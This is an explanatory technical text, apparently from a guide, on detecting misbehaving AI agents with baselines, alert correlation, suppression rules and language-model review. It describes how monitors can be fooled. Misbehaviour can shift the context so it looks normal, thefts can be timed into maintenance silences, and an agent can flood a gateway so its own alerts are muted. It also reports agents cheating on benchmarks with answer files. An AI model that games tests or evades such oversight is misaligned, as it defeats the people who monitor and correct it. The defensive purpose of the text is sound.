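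Müller also suggests quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the metric directly. For example, it could predict the duration that only 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions should exceed under current conditions. The method allows the spread to vary and doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it needs many sessions, because only about ten in a training set of 10,000 exceed the 99.9th percentile.

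More complex models can predict several metrics together. *Flow-CAD* (2026) describes a neural network that learns the joint distribution of behaviour for each context. It scores a reading by how poorly it fits that distribution, after scaling each metric and capping extreme values so that none dominates the total. For a team with a few metrics and some numerical context, a linear regression or a small set of trees is a better starting point because a reviewer can see the predicted value and how the model reached it.

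### Similar agents at the same moment

Peer comparison uses other agents as the baseline. Suppose the wholesaler runs ten stock agents, one per warehouse, on the same database. At 3 p.m. nine of them take 18 to 23 seconds per session, with a median of 20 seconds and a median absolute deviation of 1 second. The tenth takes 31 seconds, which gives it a robust z-score of (31 − 20) / 1.4826, or 7.4. Peer comparison therefore flags only the tenth agent, while a baseline built from quiet mornings would have flagged all ten.

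The method works even when nobody has measured the cause of the slowdown, because the cause affects every peer. It needs little history, but it needs enough comparable agents running at once. Five is a bare minimum for a median, and the estimated spread is unreliable even with ten. The monitor should exclude the agent under examination from the comparison group.

Agents that do the same job can differ in lasting ways. If the tenth warehouse has a slow connection that always adds 10 seconds, 31 seconds is normal for it. The team can record each agent's usual difference from its peers and raise an alert when that difference changes, though this requires some past readings from each agent.

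Du and colleagues locate hardware faults using a similar assumption, that processes sharing one model across several chips should behave alike. Their exploratory script checks for shifts in the share of each cycle that an operation takes. Agents are less alike than such processes because they receive different requests.

Comparing an agent with its peers fails when all the agents change together. If a poisoned document or a faulty release causes every agent to copy customer records, each will look normal beside the others. A separate detector should therefore track the group's median reading over time.

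How a team forms the groups also matters. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) describes a proof of concept that uses more than 30 features, including data access and query terms, to cluster agents and find those that deviate. Clustering can reveal types of agent that nobody has labelled. But if a monitor regroups agents by their latest behaviour, an agent that starts exporting data may join a cluster of export agents and look normal there. A team should base groups on an agent's assigned job or on its behaviour in an earlier period that people have reviewed.

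### Baselines for the user, agent and organisation

A session can be normal for an agent but unusual for the person using it. In a March conference talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described a monitor that takes both the agent and the user into account. It covers Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, without reading customers' prompts. An online summary of the same title, based on the talk's transcript, describes how it works.

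The monitor compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation. The measures include the number of database calls, the share of available data the session reads, and how rarely agents access the fields involved. The monitor calculates how many standard deviations the session is from each baseline, then combines the results. It updates the baselines daily and produces alerts 12 to 24 hours after the activity.

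Suppose a warehouse assistant who normally asks about three items tells the stock agent to list the whole catalogue. The agent does this for managers every day, so the request is normal against the agent's baseline but unusual against the assistant's. If the cause is the quarterly count, many users will be making the same request, and the organisation's baseline may help to explain it. If somebody has stolen the assistant's password, the request may deviate only from the user baseline. A monitor that required a deviation from all three baselines (agent, user and organisation) would miss the theft.

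One large but harmless request can exceed the limits on all three baselines at once, because all three comparisons use the reading from the same session. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, an online guide that draws on the talk, describes a deviation on all three as nearly impossible by chance. That would be true if the comparisons were independent. With normal distributions and a three-sigma limit, all three would then exceed it in about one session in 400 million.

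Each day, the monitor screens about 1.8 million prompts from more than 12,000 active agents and raises fewer than 30 alerts. One person could review that many, but the low number doesn't show that the alerts are correct. If a monitor gave each of 12,000 harmless agents one normally distributed score a day and flagged scores more than three standard deviations above the average, it would raise about 16 alerts by chance. The summary doesn't report what share of alerts investigators confirmed or what share of abuse the monitor caught. The team was still working on scoring past alerts and planned an exercise with simulated attackers before letting the monitor stop sessions automatically.

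The lessons that apply most widely are about the data. Early logs didn't record which user and agent were responsible for an action, so the team couldn't build the baselines until engineers linked the two. The team also dropped a query complexity score that it had expected to reveal theft. Agents write their own queries, so the score mostly reflected the agent's design.

New agents produce extra alerts for about 14 days while the monitor builds their baselines. No published study has established the best length for this period, according to *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*. Fourteen daily totals give only a rough estimate of how much an agent's activity normally varies. If the totals are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate. The period also includes only two Sundays. Until an agent has more history, the monitor can compare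 it mainly with the user and organisation baselines and with other agents that do the same job.

The vendor paper *Agent Behavior Analytics*, from Exabeam, points out that many agents run for only one operation and end before a monitor can learn their normal behaviour. A baseline for such agents should cover every instance created from the same template. A user's history also stops being useful when the user changes jobs. Salesforce recommends either resetting the baseline or checking the account against the normal pattern for its new role.

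### LatencyPrism: a conditional baseline for model servers

Du and colleagues developed LatencyPrism at Alibaba Cloud to tell whether a model server is slow because it has more work or because of a fault. They report that it has run on thousands of accelerator chips for over six months.

A model server first processes the prompt (prefill), then generates the reply one token at a time (decode). Each decode step produces the next token for every request in the batch. LatencyPrism focuses on decode because prefill times vary widely even for prompts of the same length, depending on how much of the text is cached. Du and colleagues add that users tolerate a delay before the reply better than interruptions during it. They also exclude the time spent scheduling a batch, which depends on the state of the whole system rather than the work in that batch.

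The baseline predicts how long each decode step should take. Its main inputs are the batch size B, the text length L (the prompt plus the reply so far) and their product, B × L. The server reads stored data for every earlier token in each request, so the product reflects the step's memory traffic.

LatencyPrism predicts a step's duration with gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree groups steps by their features and predicts a value for each group, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The trees suit this task because servers overlap computation with other work. A step lasts until the slower of the two finishes, so the relationship between its features and its duration changes abruptly when the slower one changes.

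The monitor then measures how much slower each step was than predicted:

error = the larger of 0 and (actual time − predicted time) / actual time

A step that takes 30 milliseconds instead of a predicted 20 has an error of 0.33, while a step faster than predicted has an error of 0. LatencyPrism averages the error over the last ten steps and raises an alert when the average exceeds a control limit. This limit is the mean plus three standard deviations of the errors in the training data, capped at a manually chosen maximum. When it raises an alert, LatencyPrism can also start recording in detail, which adds about 7% overhead, compared with less than 0.5% for routine monitoring.

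#### Results with injected faults

Du and colleagues tested the detector by deliberately causing faults, such as overloaded processors, reduced clock speeds, memory swapping to disk and saturated connections between chips. They compared three ways of turning the prediction error into an alert.

| Limit on the prediction error | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
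| Three-sigma limit, single steps | 0.960 | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.84% |
| Three-sigma limit, average of ten steps | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.59% |
| Fixed limit of 15%, average of ten steps | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.00% |

The second version, which they chose as the default, achieved the headline F1 of 0.98. The fixed limit scored higher, but they considered a hand-picked 15% impractical for varied workloads. That such a simple limit could separate faults from normal steps suggests that the faults were large and that most of the accuracy came from the prediction. All three versions use the prediction, so the comparison doesn't show how much the prediction improved on a fixed limit for raw response time.

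A server that ran 20 steps a second would produce about 10,000 false signals a day if the false positive rate of 0.59% applied to every step. Many would come in clusters, because neighbouring averages share most of their steps.

#### Choosing the less accurate model

Du and colleagues rejected the model with the most accurate predictions. They compared models by R², the share of the variation in duration that a model explains. The trees reached an R² of 0.989 and an average error of 1.5% with all available features, compared with 0.963 and 6.1% with the selected features.

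The more accurate model relied mainly on features from a later stage, in which the server processes results while the next computation runs. These features predicted duration because of how that software scheduled its tasks, not because they determined how much work the chip had to do, so the relationship might disappear after a software update. The selected features, by contrast, had a physical explanation, which also gives an engineer a starting point for investigating an alert.

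With the selected features, training on raw production data stabilised after about 1,000 samples, or a few minutes of traffic. More than 90% of predictions were then within 10% of the actual time. The approach also worked with different serving software and a larger model. New workloads and hardware need a short warm-up. A fault present during training may never cause an alert, because it becomes part of the baseline.

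These results concern server faults, and none of the tests involved a misbehaving agent. If a hijacked agent sends huge documents to the model, LatencyPrism predicts a longer time because there is more text, and it raises no alert. That is correct for finding server faults, because the server is working normally. But a monitor for agent behaviour would be wrong to treat the extra text as an explanation for the longer time.

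### Adjusting for something the agent changes

The main danger of a conditional baseline is that misbehaviour can change the context in a way that makes the misbehaviour look normal. Suppose an agent that normally sends 20 requests a minute gets stuck in a loop and sends 600. Other agents send 400, so the total is 1,000. At that load, the baseline expects sessions to take 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3. The looping agent's sessions take 21 seconds, only 0.3 standard deviations longer than expected.

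The monitor should use the load from the other agents instead. At 400 requests a minute, the expected session time is 4 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the same 21-second session scores about 21. The team also has to build the baseline from other agents' load, or the expected values won't match. The monitor compares a well-behaved agent that sends 20 of the 1,000 requests with the baseline for 980, so it doesn't flag that agent for a slowdown the runaway agent caused.

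Excluding one agent from the load measure isn't enough if it has delegated the work. If the agent starts nine helpers and each sends 60 requests a minute, excluding only the agent leaves the helpers' 540 requests a minute in the measure. The monitor should exclude all activity that originates from the same original request, which requires each agent to pass an identifier to its helpers.

The misbehaviour can also increase the other agents' load, because retries on the slow database might turn their 400 requests into 600. Leaving automatic retries out of the count reduces this effect. Using the load measured just before the problem began avoids it, but that measurement becomes out of date during a long session.

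Duration is also an indirect sign of this problem, and the thirtyfold rise in the agent's request rate is a more direct one. Wilkinghoff and colleagues note that context can be anomalous too, and suggest checking both the context and the reading for deviations. A monitor that adjusts for load should therefore also track the load and each agent's contribution to it.

#### Which variables to include

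A good adjustment variable affects the metric but doesn't depend on what the agent does. Variables that the agent changes during a session are usually better used as metrics. The table applies this rule to a monitor for misbehaviour.

| Variable | Adjust for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Load from unrelated agents | Yes | It slows the session, and the agent has little control over it |
| Time of day, holidays, scheduled jobs | Yes | They change demand, though an attacker can choose a busy time |
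| Task type assigned from the request | Usually | It changes the work required, but a malicious user can choose the request |
| Task type inferred from tool calls | No | Misbehaviour can change the label |
| Version of the agent or model | After reviewing sessions from the new version | A new version may bring new misbehaviour |
| Output tokens, tool calls, rows retrieved | No | They measure what the agent did |
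| Automatic retries after a failure elsewhere | Yes, if unrelated agents have the same failures | The failure explains the extra attempts |
| Retries that the model requests | No | They are part of the agent's conduct |

The right choice of context depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. LatencyPrism uses the length of the reply because a longer reply gives the server more work. A monitor that looks for agents leaking data shouldn't use reply length to explain a long session, because the extra text might be the leaked data.

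Prediction accuracy is a poor guide to choosing context variables. The number of rows retrieved may predict session duration better than any other variable, and adding it will increase R². The model will then predict a long duration for a session that copies the whole customer file, so that session's residual will be close to zero. A team that automatically selects variables for accuracy will therefore tend to include those that hide misbehaviour.

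If a team is unsure whether to adjust for a context variable, it can calculate each session's score with and without it. Sessions that score high only when the variable is left out would go unflagged after the adjustment, so reviewing a sample of them will show whether they are usually harmless. The team can then plant known misbehaviour in test sessions to measure how much the adjustment lowers recall.

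## Correlating an alert with events elsewhere in the system

A conditional baseline adjusts only for circumstances that the team thought to include. When an alert fires, the cause may be the agent's misbehaviour, a supplier's outage or another department's release. Contextual correlation means checking the alert against events and readings elsewhere in the system to find its likely cause.

### From an alert to a decision

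Suppose the wholesaler now runs 40 agents that reach its databases, the language model and the internet through one gateway. At 14:10 the monitor flags a session in which the stock agent took 11.5 seconds instead of the usual 5.3. An engineer, or a program, can work through these steps:

1. **Collect events from the same period**, starting some time before the session. These include other alerts, scheduled jobs and configuration changes.
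2. **Follow the trace** to the services the agent depends on. If the lookup took 2.4 seconds but the database worked on it for only 0.4, the other 2 seconds went on the journey there and back.
3. **Check other agents** that use the same services, and a few that don't.
4. **Look for releases and outages** that affect those services, including notices from outside suppliers.
5. **Test the proposed cause** against the timing, size and scope of the change.
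6. **Decide** whether to group, lower, keep or raise the alert.

The second step works only if each service passes the trace identifier on to the next. Model suppliers rarely return their own spans, so the engineer may have only the total time for each model call.

A faulty gateway is a good explanation if it passes all three tests in step 5. For timing, the gateway must slow down before the sessions do, and the sessions should recover when it recovers. For size, an extra 2 seconds on each of the session's three calls adds 6 seconds, which accounts for almost all of the 6.2 seconds that need explaining. If the session had taken a minute, nearly 49 seconds would remain unexplained. For scope, agents on the gateway should be slow and agents elsewhere normal. If agents on a second gateway are just as slow, the cause is probably something the two gateways share. Agents do different work, so comparing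 their residuals is better than comparing their raw durations.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Other open alerts are of the same type and probably have the same cause | 38 agents are slow on one gateway |
| Lower | The cause accounts for everything unusual in the session | The stock agent was 6 seconds slow and did nothing else out of the ordinary |
| Keep | The engineer finds no cause, or one that covers only some of the readings | The agent was slow and also contacted a new host |
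| Raise | The search turns up further grounds for suspicion | Three agents contacted the same new host within an hour |

The component with the most obvious symptoms may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues give an example in which one agent changes its data format, then a second agent's tool call fails, and then a third agent's check fails. A detector may flag all three agents, but only the first needs repair.

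Language models can make the same mistake when they diagnose failures. *AgentTrace* (2026) presents a method for finding root causes in the traces of multi-agent systems and compares it with a language model that reads the whole trace. In 47.4% of its 173 errors, the language model chose the step where the problem appeared instead of the step that caused it. A team that asks a model for the cause should therefore also check the steps that led to the one it names.

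### Why coincidence in time is weak evidence

An engineer who searches the hour before an alert will often find something to blame. Suppose a company makes 12 releases a day at random times. The chance that any given hour contains at least one is:

1 − e^(−12/24) = 39%

If a release caused the alert within the hour, the engineer will find one, but 39% of hours contain a release anyway. Finding one therefore raises the odds that a release was the cause by a factor of only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.5. If the engineer also counts scheduled jobs, configuration changes and brief outages, and there are 48 such events a day, 86% of hours contain one and the factor falls to about 1.2.

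Narrowing the search makes a coincidence more informative. If only one release a day affects a service in the agent's trace, 4% of hours contain such a release, and finding one raises the odds that a release explains the alert by a factor of about 25. This still overstates the evidence, because releases and agent activity both cluster in working hours.

Comparing versions gives better evidence than comparing times. If only sessions on the new version are slow during a gradual release, load and network trouble are unlikely causes, since they would affect both versions. The team can also undo the release and see whether the metric recovers. Neither test rules out misbehaviour, because the new version may have introduced it.

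### Grouping duplicate alerts

Reviewing 38 alerts about the same slow gateway at ten minutes each would take more than six hours and use up most of a daily budget of 50 alerts. Grouping turns them into one item. Prometheus' documentation for *Alertmanager*, a widely used open-source alerting tool, gives the example of a network failure that cuts half the copies of a service off from their database. The tool can group the hundreds of resulting alerts by server cluster and alert name and send a single notification that still lists every affected copy.

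A group should contain only one type of alert. If the monitor grouped everything that happened on the gateway that afternoon, the stock agent's contact with a new host would become one line among 38 alerts about slow responses. The monitor should instead give that contact its own item and link it to the group.

The choice of grouping fields also matters for security. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system that investigates intrusions into cloud storage, where listing a folder and fetching two files can create eight or more log records. The system groups records that share a source address, access key, account and storage location, and closes the group after 15 minutes without activity. It uses only fields that the cloud provider fills in. If it used a field that the client supplies, such as the name of the client's software, an intruder could split one attack into many small groups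 by changing the name. An agent monitor should likewise group by the credentials or identifiers that the gateway assigns, not by a task name that the agent writes. The 15-minute wait delays the result, so a rule that has to stop an agent immediately can't depend on this grouping.

In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe repetitive alerts in a large cloud operation, based on more than 200 systems at an unnamed internet company. Over 70% of the systems raised at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some raised tens of thousands a day without a single failure. The causes included overlapping rules, thresholds within the normal range and a scheduled restart that triggered large numbers of alerts every night.

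Their filter adds an artificial alert that fires every minute, then learns which real alerts regularly occur alongside it, since these are probably background noise. In tests on four systems, the filter removed 94% to 95.5% of alerts. Two simpler methods removed 87% to 91%. One dropped any alert similar to another from the previous minute, and the other kept only the central alert of each cluster. Both discarded some alerts that engineers needed to diagnose failures.

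AlertGuardian also lost some critical alerts. On one gaming platform it cut 300,000 alerts a day to about 15,000, with an F1 of 0.92 for critical ones. That may be acceptable for finding faults, but the frequency of an alert does not reliably show that it is harmless. An agent that copied customer records every night would produce the same regular pattern as the restart. A monitor for misbehaviour should therefore keep duplicates in their group, where a reviewer can open them, rather than delete them.

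### A worked example in odds

We can use odds to combine evidence of an outage with evidence of misbehaviour. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose misbehaviour causes 1 in 100 alerts like the stock agent's, and in the other 99 the agent is behaving properly and the network is at fault. The prior odds of misbehaviour are then 1:99.

The engineer finds that 38 of the 40 agents on the gateway slowed down together. Suppose this is 16 times likelier under a network fault than under misbehaviour by the stock agent. The odds of misbehaviour become:

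1 : (99 × 16) = 1 : 1,584

That is a probability of about 0.06%. The 38 slow agents count as one piece of evidence because a single fault in their shared gateway would slow them all.

The trace also shows that the stock agent contacted a host it had never used before. Suppose this is 300 times likelier under misbehaviour than under a network fault. The odds become:

300 : 1,584 = 1 : 5.28

The probability of misbehaviour is now 1 / 6.28, or about 16%, far above the 2% cut-off for review in the earlier cost example. The outage explains the delay but not the new host, so the alert stays open. A team that had closed the alert on seeing the shared slowdown would have missed the new host, which is more important than the delay.

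Multiplying the two factors assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. In other words, once we know whether the agent is misbehaving, the slowdown tells us nothing more about whether it would contact a new host. The assumption could fail in either direction:

- **The outage may cause the contact.** The agent's program might switch to a backup server when the gateway is slow. If that makes the new host only 10 times likelier under misbehaviour, the odds are 10:1,584 and the probability is 0.6%.
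- **Misbehaviour may cause the slowdown.** The agent might be sending so much data to the new host that it has saturated the gateway. If the shared slowdown is then equally likely under both explanations, it no longer counts against misbehaviour. The odds are 300:99 and the probability is 75%.

The 16% is therefore more useful as a guide to what to check next than as an estimate. The engineer should check whether the host is a listed backup server and how much data the agent sent there. Few teams have measured likelihoods for such events, but rough ones still show which assumption the decision depends on.

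### Automated root-cause analysis on model servers

Software can do some of this work by ranking the components most likely to have caused a failure. Scheinert and colleagues tested whether such methods, most of which came from research on conventional web services, would still work on servers running a language model.

The test system ran four copies of a small open model, each with its own GPU, and received five requests a second. The researchers introduced one fault at a time into one of three worker processes, for a minute each:

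- **Processor:** 16 extra threads ran at full load.
- **Memory:** a leak took up 8 gigabytes.
- **Network:** all incoming traffic arrived one second late.
- **GPU:** the power limit fell from 300 watts to 150.

They repeated each fault 30 times, for 120 in all. Each method received the telemetry from the fault and the five minutes before it, along with the time the fault began. It then ranked six components: the three workers, the head process that helps distribute requests, the gateway and a management program. Of the 24 methods, 20 used metrics (including random choice, as a control), two used traces, and two combined metrics, traces and logs. The table gives the share of faults for which a method ranked the right component first.

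| Method | Data | Processor | Memory | Network | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | Metrics | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA | Metrics | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| BARO | Metrics | 13% | 77% | 33% | 20% |
| MM-BARO | Metrics, traces and logs | 13% | 77% | 33% | 10% |
| TraceRCA | Traces | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice | None | 17% | 10% | 30% | 23% |

NSigma, one of the simplest methods, ranks components by how many standard deviations their metrics have moved from their earlier level. Mishra and colleagues warn that the largest deviation is often a symptom rather than the cause. NSigma worked well here for processor and network faults, probably because those faults changed the faulty worker's metrics more than any other component's.

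On first-place results, NSigma beat both methods that combine several sources on every fault except memory, and MM-BARO, the version of BARO with traces and logs, never beat BARO. These results don't support Scheinert and colleagues' conclusion that the combined methods were the most accurate. The combined methods look better when the top three candidates count, but that is an easier test when there are only six candidates.

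Methods that use traces did badly because a model server handles requests in shared batches, so a trace of one request doesn't show which component delayed it. These methods often identified the gateway, where the delay became visible, as the cause. Three other methods among the six whose errors the researchers examined did the same. An agent monitor could make a similar mistake by flagging an agent when a service it depends on is slow, or by flagging the gateway when one agent is flooding it with requests.

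Network faults were the hardest to create and diagnose. The network delay also affected the programs that collected telemetry from the workers, so the data was probably incomplete, and some methods produced no answer. The researchers often had to restart the system by hand. When monitoring agents, too, an outage can remove the evidence needed to recognise it. Sending telemetry over a separate network path, or storing it locally until the connection recovers, reduces this risk.

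Judged by accuracy alone, though, GPU faults were worse. NSigma's score fell from 93% on network faults to 17% on GPU faults, about what random guessing would achieve. Halving the GPU's power slowed the model's replies but didn't change the standard readings for GPU use and memory, and no method scored above 37% on this fault. Three methods scored exactly 33% on all four faults, the same score a method would get by always naming the same worker. Scheinert and colleagues recommend adding measures such as token rates, the time to the first token and delays in individual processes.

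Even good telemetry can be misread. In one case, a memory fault stopped a worker, and the others took over its requests in larger batches. Each request took longer, but the number of prompt tokens processed per second rose, which an engineer could easily mistake for an improvement.

Live diagnosis is harder than this test. The load was steady, only one fault occurred at a time, and the methods were given its start time. None of the faults came from an agent's behaviour. A method that ranks six components will put one of them first even when the real cause is an agent outside the list. The top candidate should therefore go through the same checks of timing, size and scope as any other proposed cause.

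### Violations that only several sessions reveal

Correlation can also uncover misbehaviour in sessions that look harmless individually. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks for parts of a ransomware attack in separate conversations, such as a script that encrypts files and a page demanding payment. Neither request proves much on its own among hundreds of ordinary requests about file recovery and website maintenance.

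The Meerkat system searches stored trajectories for sets of sessions that together break a rule. It converts each trajectory into an embedding and groups similar ones in nested clusters. A language-model agent receives the clusters, the trajectories and a rule in ordinary language, for example that nobody should be able to combine answers from different sessions to do harm. The agent opens suspicious clusters, compares their sessions and scores each session by how likely it is to belong to a set that breaks the rule.

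In the hardest tests, 6 harmful sessions were hidden among about 600. Stein and colleagues measured average precision, which is higher when harmful sessions rank nearer the top. A random order would score about 0.02. On requests related to biological misuse, a monitor that read one session at a time scored close to 0, while Meerkat reached 0.14 with the open model Qwen3.5. Even with this improvement, a reviewer working down the list would still open many harmless sessions. On ten of the cybersecurity cases, Meerkat scored 0.10, slightly below the 0.11 of a simpler statistical monitor.

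Results also varied between runs. In one hard case, the share of runs that ranked sessions better than chance rose from 10% to 50% when the model used about 13 times as many reasoning tokens. A single search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there. Accuracy fell as the number of harmless sessions grew, and adversaries who knew how the system worked could reduce it almost to chance.

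Meerkat was more successful at finding cheating in real test records. Stein and colleagues used it to examine 364 trajectories from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents. The entry's developers had supplied an instruction file containing the exact answers to two tasks. When the researchers replaced every result that involved such a file with the result from the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the entry dropped to 14th place. On CyBench, a cybersecurity test, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, about four times as many as earlier audits. A monitor that read only the right session might have caught some of these cases, so they don't all show that combining sessions was necessary.

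Meerkat works on stored records, but Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a live monitor that pools weak signals across accounts in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. In simulated traffic, the monitor detected distributed attacks about 30% earlier, though the advantage was smaller when harmless traffic was very heavy.

Deleting low-priority alerts makes this kind of search harder. One agent's brief contact with a new host may not justify a review today, but it could matter next week if five other agents contact the same host.

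### Suppressing or annotating alerts during known disturbances

When a team knows about a disturbance, it can suppress or annotate the alerts it expects the disturbance to cause. Suppressing an alert means nobody receives a notification, while annotating it means the monitor still raises the alert, often at a lower priority, with a note about the disturbance.

Prometheus can suppress alerts in two ways. A silence mutes matching alerts for a set time, such as a maintenance window. Inhibition mutes some alerts while another is firing. For example, an alert that a cluster is unreachable can mute every other alert from that cluster. Grafana, another monitoring tool, also supports inhibition, but according to its documentation, careless rules can silently suppress alerts and make problems harder to detect.

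Suppressing alerts can let misbehaviour go undetected. If a team mutes an agent's alerts for an hour of maintenance every night, and misbehaviour happens at random times, the team will miss about 4% of the cases it would otherwise have caught. But an attacker who knows the schedule can time every theft to fall within that hour. Disturbances can also provoke misbehaviour, which the suppression would then hide.

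Another weakness of inhibition is that an agent may be able to trigger it. If an agent sends so much data to an outside host that the gateway stops responding, the alert about the gateway mutes the alerts about the agent, including the one that would have identified the agent as the cause.

Alerts missed during suppression may not reappear when it ends. Schneider Electric's *The Effects of Suppression on Alarm Displays* describes software for industrial plants that automatically acknowledges any alarm that starts and clears during suppression, so operators would not see it on their alarm displays afterwards. If an agent monitor worked this way, an alert for a four-minute theft during an hour of maintenance would also be missing from the display.

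As a compromise, the same software's main alarm shows how many related alarms it has suppressed and gives access to a list of the affected items, according to Schneider Electric's *The Effects of Alarm Suppression in Geo SCADA Expert*. An agent monitor could likewise send one notification for slow sessions during an outage and keep the individual alerts for a reviewer to sample later.

Annotating alerts preserves monitoring coverage but takes more of the reviewers' time unless the monitor also groups the alerts. A vague note such as "known outage" may also encourage a reviewer to dismiss too much. For the stock agent, a better note would be "gateway delay accounts for 6 of the 6.2 extra seconds; new host unexplained".

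Rules based on time are also difficult to get right. AlertGuardian proposes changes to alert rules, which engineers then accept or reject. Yu and colleagues report that engineers accepted 81% of its proposals to remove duplicate rules (158 of 194), but only 11% of those that dealt with timing (30 of 285). They explain that time-based conditions are prone to error when workloads vary.

Suppression is safest when it covers only the metrics that the disturbance can change, on the services it affects, and ends automatically. Alerts about actions that a disturbance can't explain should never be suppressed, especially if the harm is quick or hard to reverse. For a network fault on one gateway, a team could use these rules:

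| Alert | Treatment during the fault |
|---|---|
| Slow responses, timeouts and automatic retries through that gateway | Group them and send one notification; keep the individual alerts |
| High cost or token use | Annotate, and check whether the retries account for the amount |
| Repeated tool calls that the model itself requests | Annotate and keep open |
| Missing telemetry | Group if all agents on the gateway are affected; raise if only one is |
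| Contact with an unapproved host, use of another account's credentials, payment without approval, bulk export or deletion of data, changes to permissions or to the monitor | Never suppress |

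## Reviewing flagged sessions with language models and people

Grouping and annotating alerts shortens the queue, but someone still has to read the remaining sessions and decide what happened. A language model can do part of that reading. In a common arrangement, a detector that needs little compute scores every session, a language model reads the flagged ones, and people decide the serious cases.

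The detector runs first, then the language model, then people, because each costs more per session than the one before. Suppose the detector costs almost nothing to run, while a review costs 10 cents by a language model and $20 by a person. In the worked case of 100,000 sessions a day, the model would cost $10,000 a day to read every session, but about $100 to read only the 1,009 that the detector flags. Having people read those 1,009 sessions would cost about $20,000.

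### What a second stage gains and loses

Of the 100,000 sessions, 10 contain misbehaviour. The detector flags 9 of them and about 1,000 harmless sessions. Suppose the language model then forwards 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Sessions left | Misbehaving | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 1,009 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
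| After the language model | 58 | 8 | 50 | 14% | 81% |

The model removes 950 false alarms a day but also dismisses nearly one real case. It can't recover the case that the detector missed, so overall recall is the detector's recall times the model's, or 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The 58 remaining alerts are slightly more than one reviewer can examine. To bring them down to 50, the model would have to send the reviewer only about 4% of the false alarms.

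A team could also shorten the queue by raising the detector's threshold. In the earlier cost table, the threshold that produced 46 alerts a day had a recall of 60%. Compared with that threshold, the second stage catches two more cases a day, with 12 more alerts.

Whether the two stages are worth using depends on the cost of a missed case. At $1,000 per miss, they cost about $3,200 a day, compared with $4,920 for the best threshold in the table. At $50,000 per miss, they cost about $96,000 a day, compared with $70,000 for having about 20 people read all 1,009 alerts. The model saves about $19,000 of reviewers' time a day but misses 0.9 real cases that they would have caught, assuming that human reviewers recognise every real case. It therefore saves money only if a missed case costs less than about $21,000.

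A team that can't risk missing real cases can use the model to rank flagged sessions instead of dismissing them. People then read from the top of the ranking, and the sessions at the bottom stay on record. Spot checks of the model's dismissals are a weak safeguard on their own. A reviewer who checked ten random dismissals a day would find a wrongly dismissed case about once every three and a half months.

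### Context that both stages lack

The model can clear a harmless session only if it has the information that explains why the session looked odd. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 false alarms come from the quarterly stock count, and neither the detector nor the model has its date. The model reads sessions in which an agent copies the whole stock table for no stated reason, and passes 60% of them to human reviewers. It passes on 5% of the other 600. That leaves 270 false alarms instead of 50, and precision falls to about 3%.

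A third model reading the same records would probably make the same mistake. Giving the second model the date of the stock count would remove most of the extra alerts. The operator should take such facts from its own calendar and logs, because an attacker can write "this is for the stock count" in a document the agent reads.

Error rates measured on ordinary sessions can also mislead, because the harmless sessions that a detector flags look abnormal and are likely to be harder to clear than average ones. In the figures for LumiMAS on CrewAI, the classifying agent failed to clear more than a third of the false alarms it received.

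Missing context also hides misbehaviour. If the telemetry omits the results of tool calls, neither stage can find the supplier's hidden instruction to double an order.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google offers a commercial version of this arrangement for agents built on its own platform. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reported in September that the service was in private preview. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

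1. **Lightweight detectors** use statistics and small machine-learning models to find outliers in the traffic.
2. **Anomaly analysis** examines the flagged sessions with a language model, which gives a verdict and explains it.
3. **Invocation-level analysis** looks closely at individual tool calls, their parameters and the state of the run at each step.

The service works on logs and traces outside the live workflow, so it doesn't delay the agent, but it also can't hold an action before it takes effect. Each finding includes a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions.

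Google's categories include tool misuse, abuse of privileges and agents that abandon their role, but also runaway loops and exhausted resources. A network fault could cause either of the last two, so a team measuring the precision of its misbehaviour alerts would have to count those two separately.

An operator has to meet several conditions before using the service:

- The agent runs on Google's Agent Runtime and uses version 1.2 or later of its Agent Development Kit for Python. Google recommends 2.1.0 or later.
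- The operator has turned on OpenTelemetry tracing and logging, including the text of prompts and responses.
- The storage for logs and traces is in the same US multi-region, and the scanner has permission to read it.
- The agent is already producing telemetry, and the operator has explicitly enabled analysis for it.

The requirement to record text matters most for privacy, because OpenTelemetry leaves that text out by default.

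Google Cloud's overview gives no false positive rate, precision or recall, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how many alerts people would have to review. Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer as saying that customers will be able to write their own detectors in ordinary language and test them on past traffic. Such a test would show how many alerts a detector would have raised, but the customer would also need past sessions labelled by people to learn how many of those alerts were correct.

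### Telling scraping from a legitimate export

Pogorelec illustrates the service with an inventory agent that has a tool for listing stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly with different starting points until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The agent may do this without errors or an explicit breach of policy, but the pattern of use is unusual.

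A buyer preparing a price comparison and a competitor copying the catalogue could both produce exactly these calls. A reviewer needs evidence beyond the list of calls to tell them apart.

| Evidence | Fits a legitimate export | Fits scraping |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | The user asks for the full catalogue and gives a reason that someone can check | The instruction comes from a document or web page that the agent read |
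| Permission | The user's job includes exporting stock data | The user may look up items but has no right to export them |
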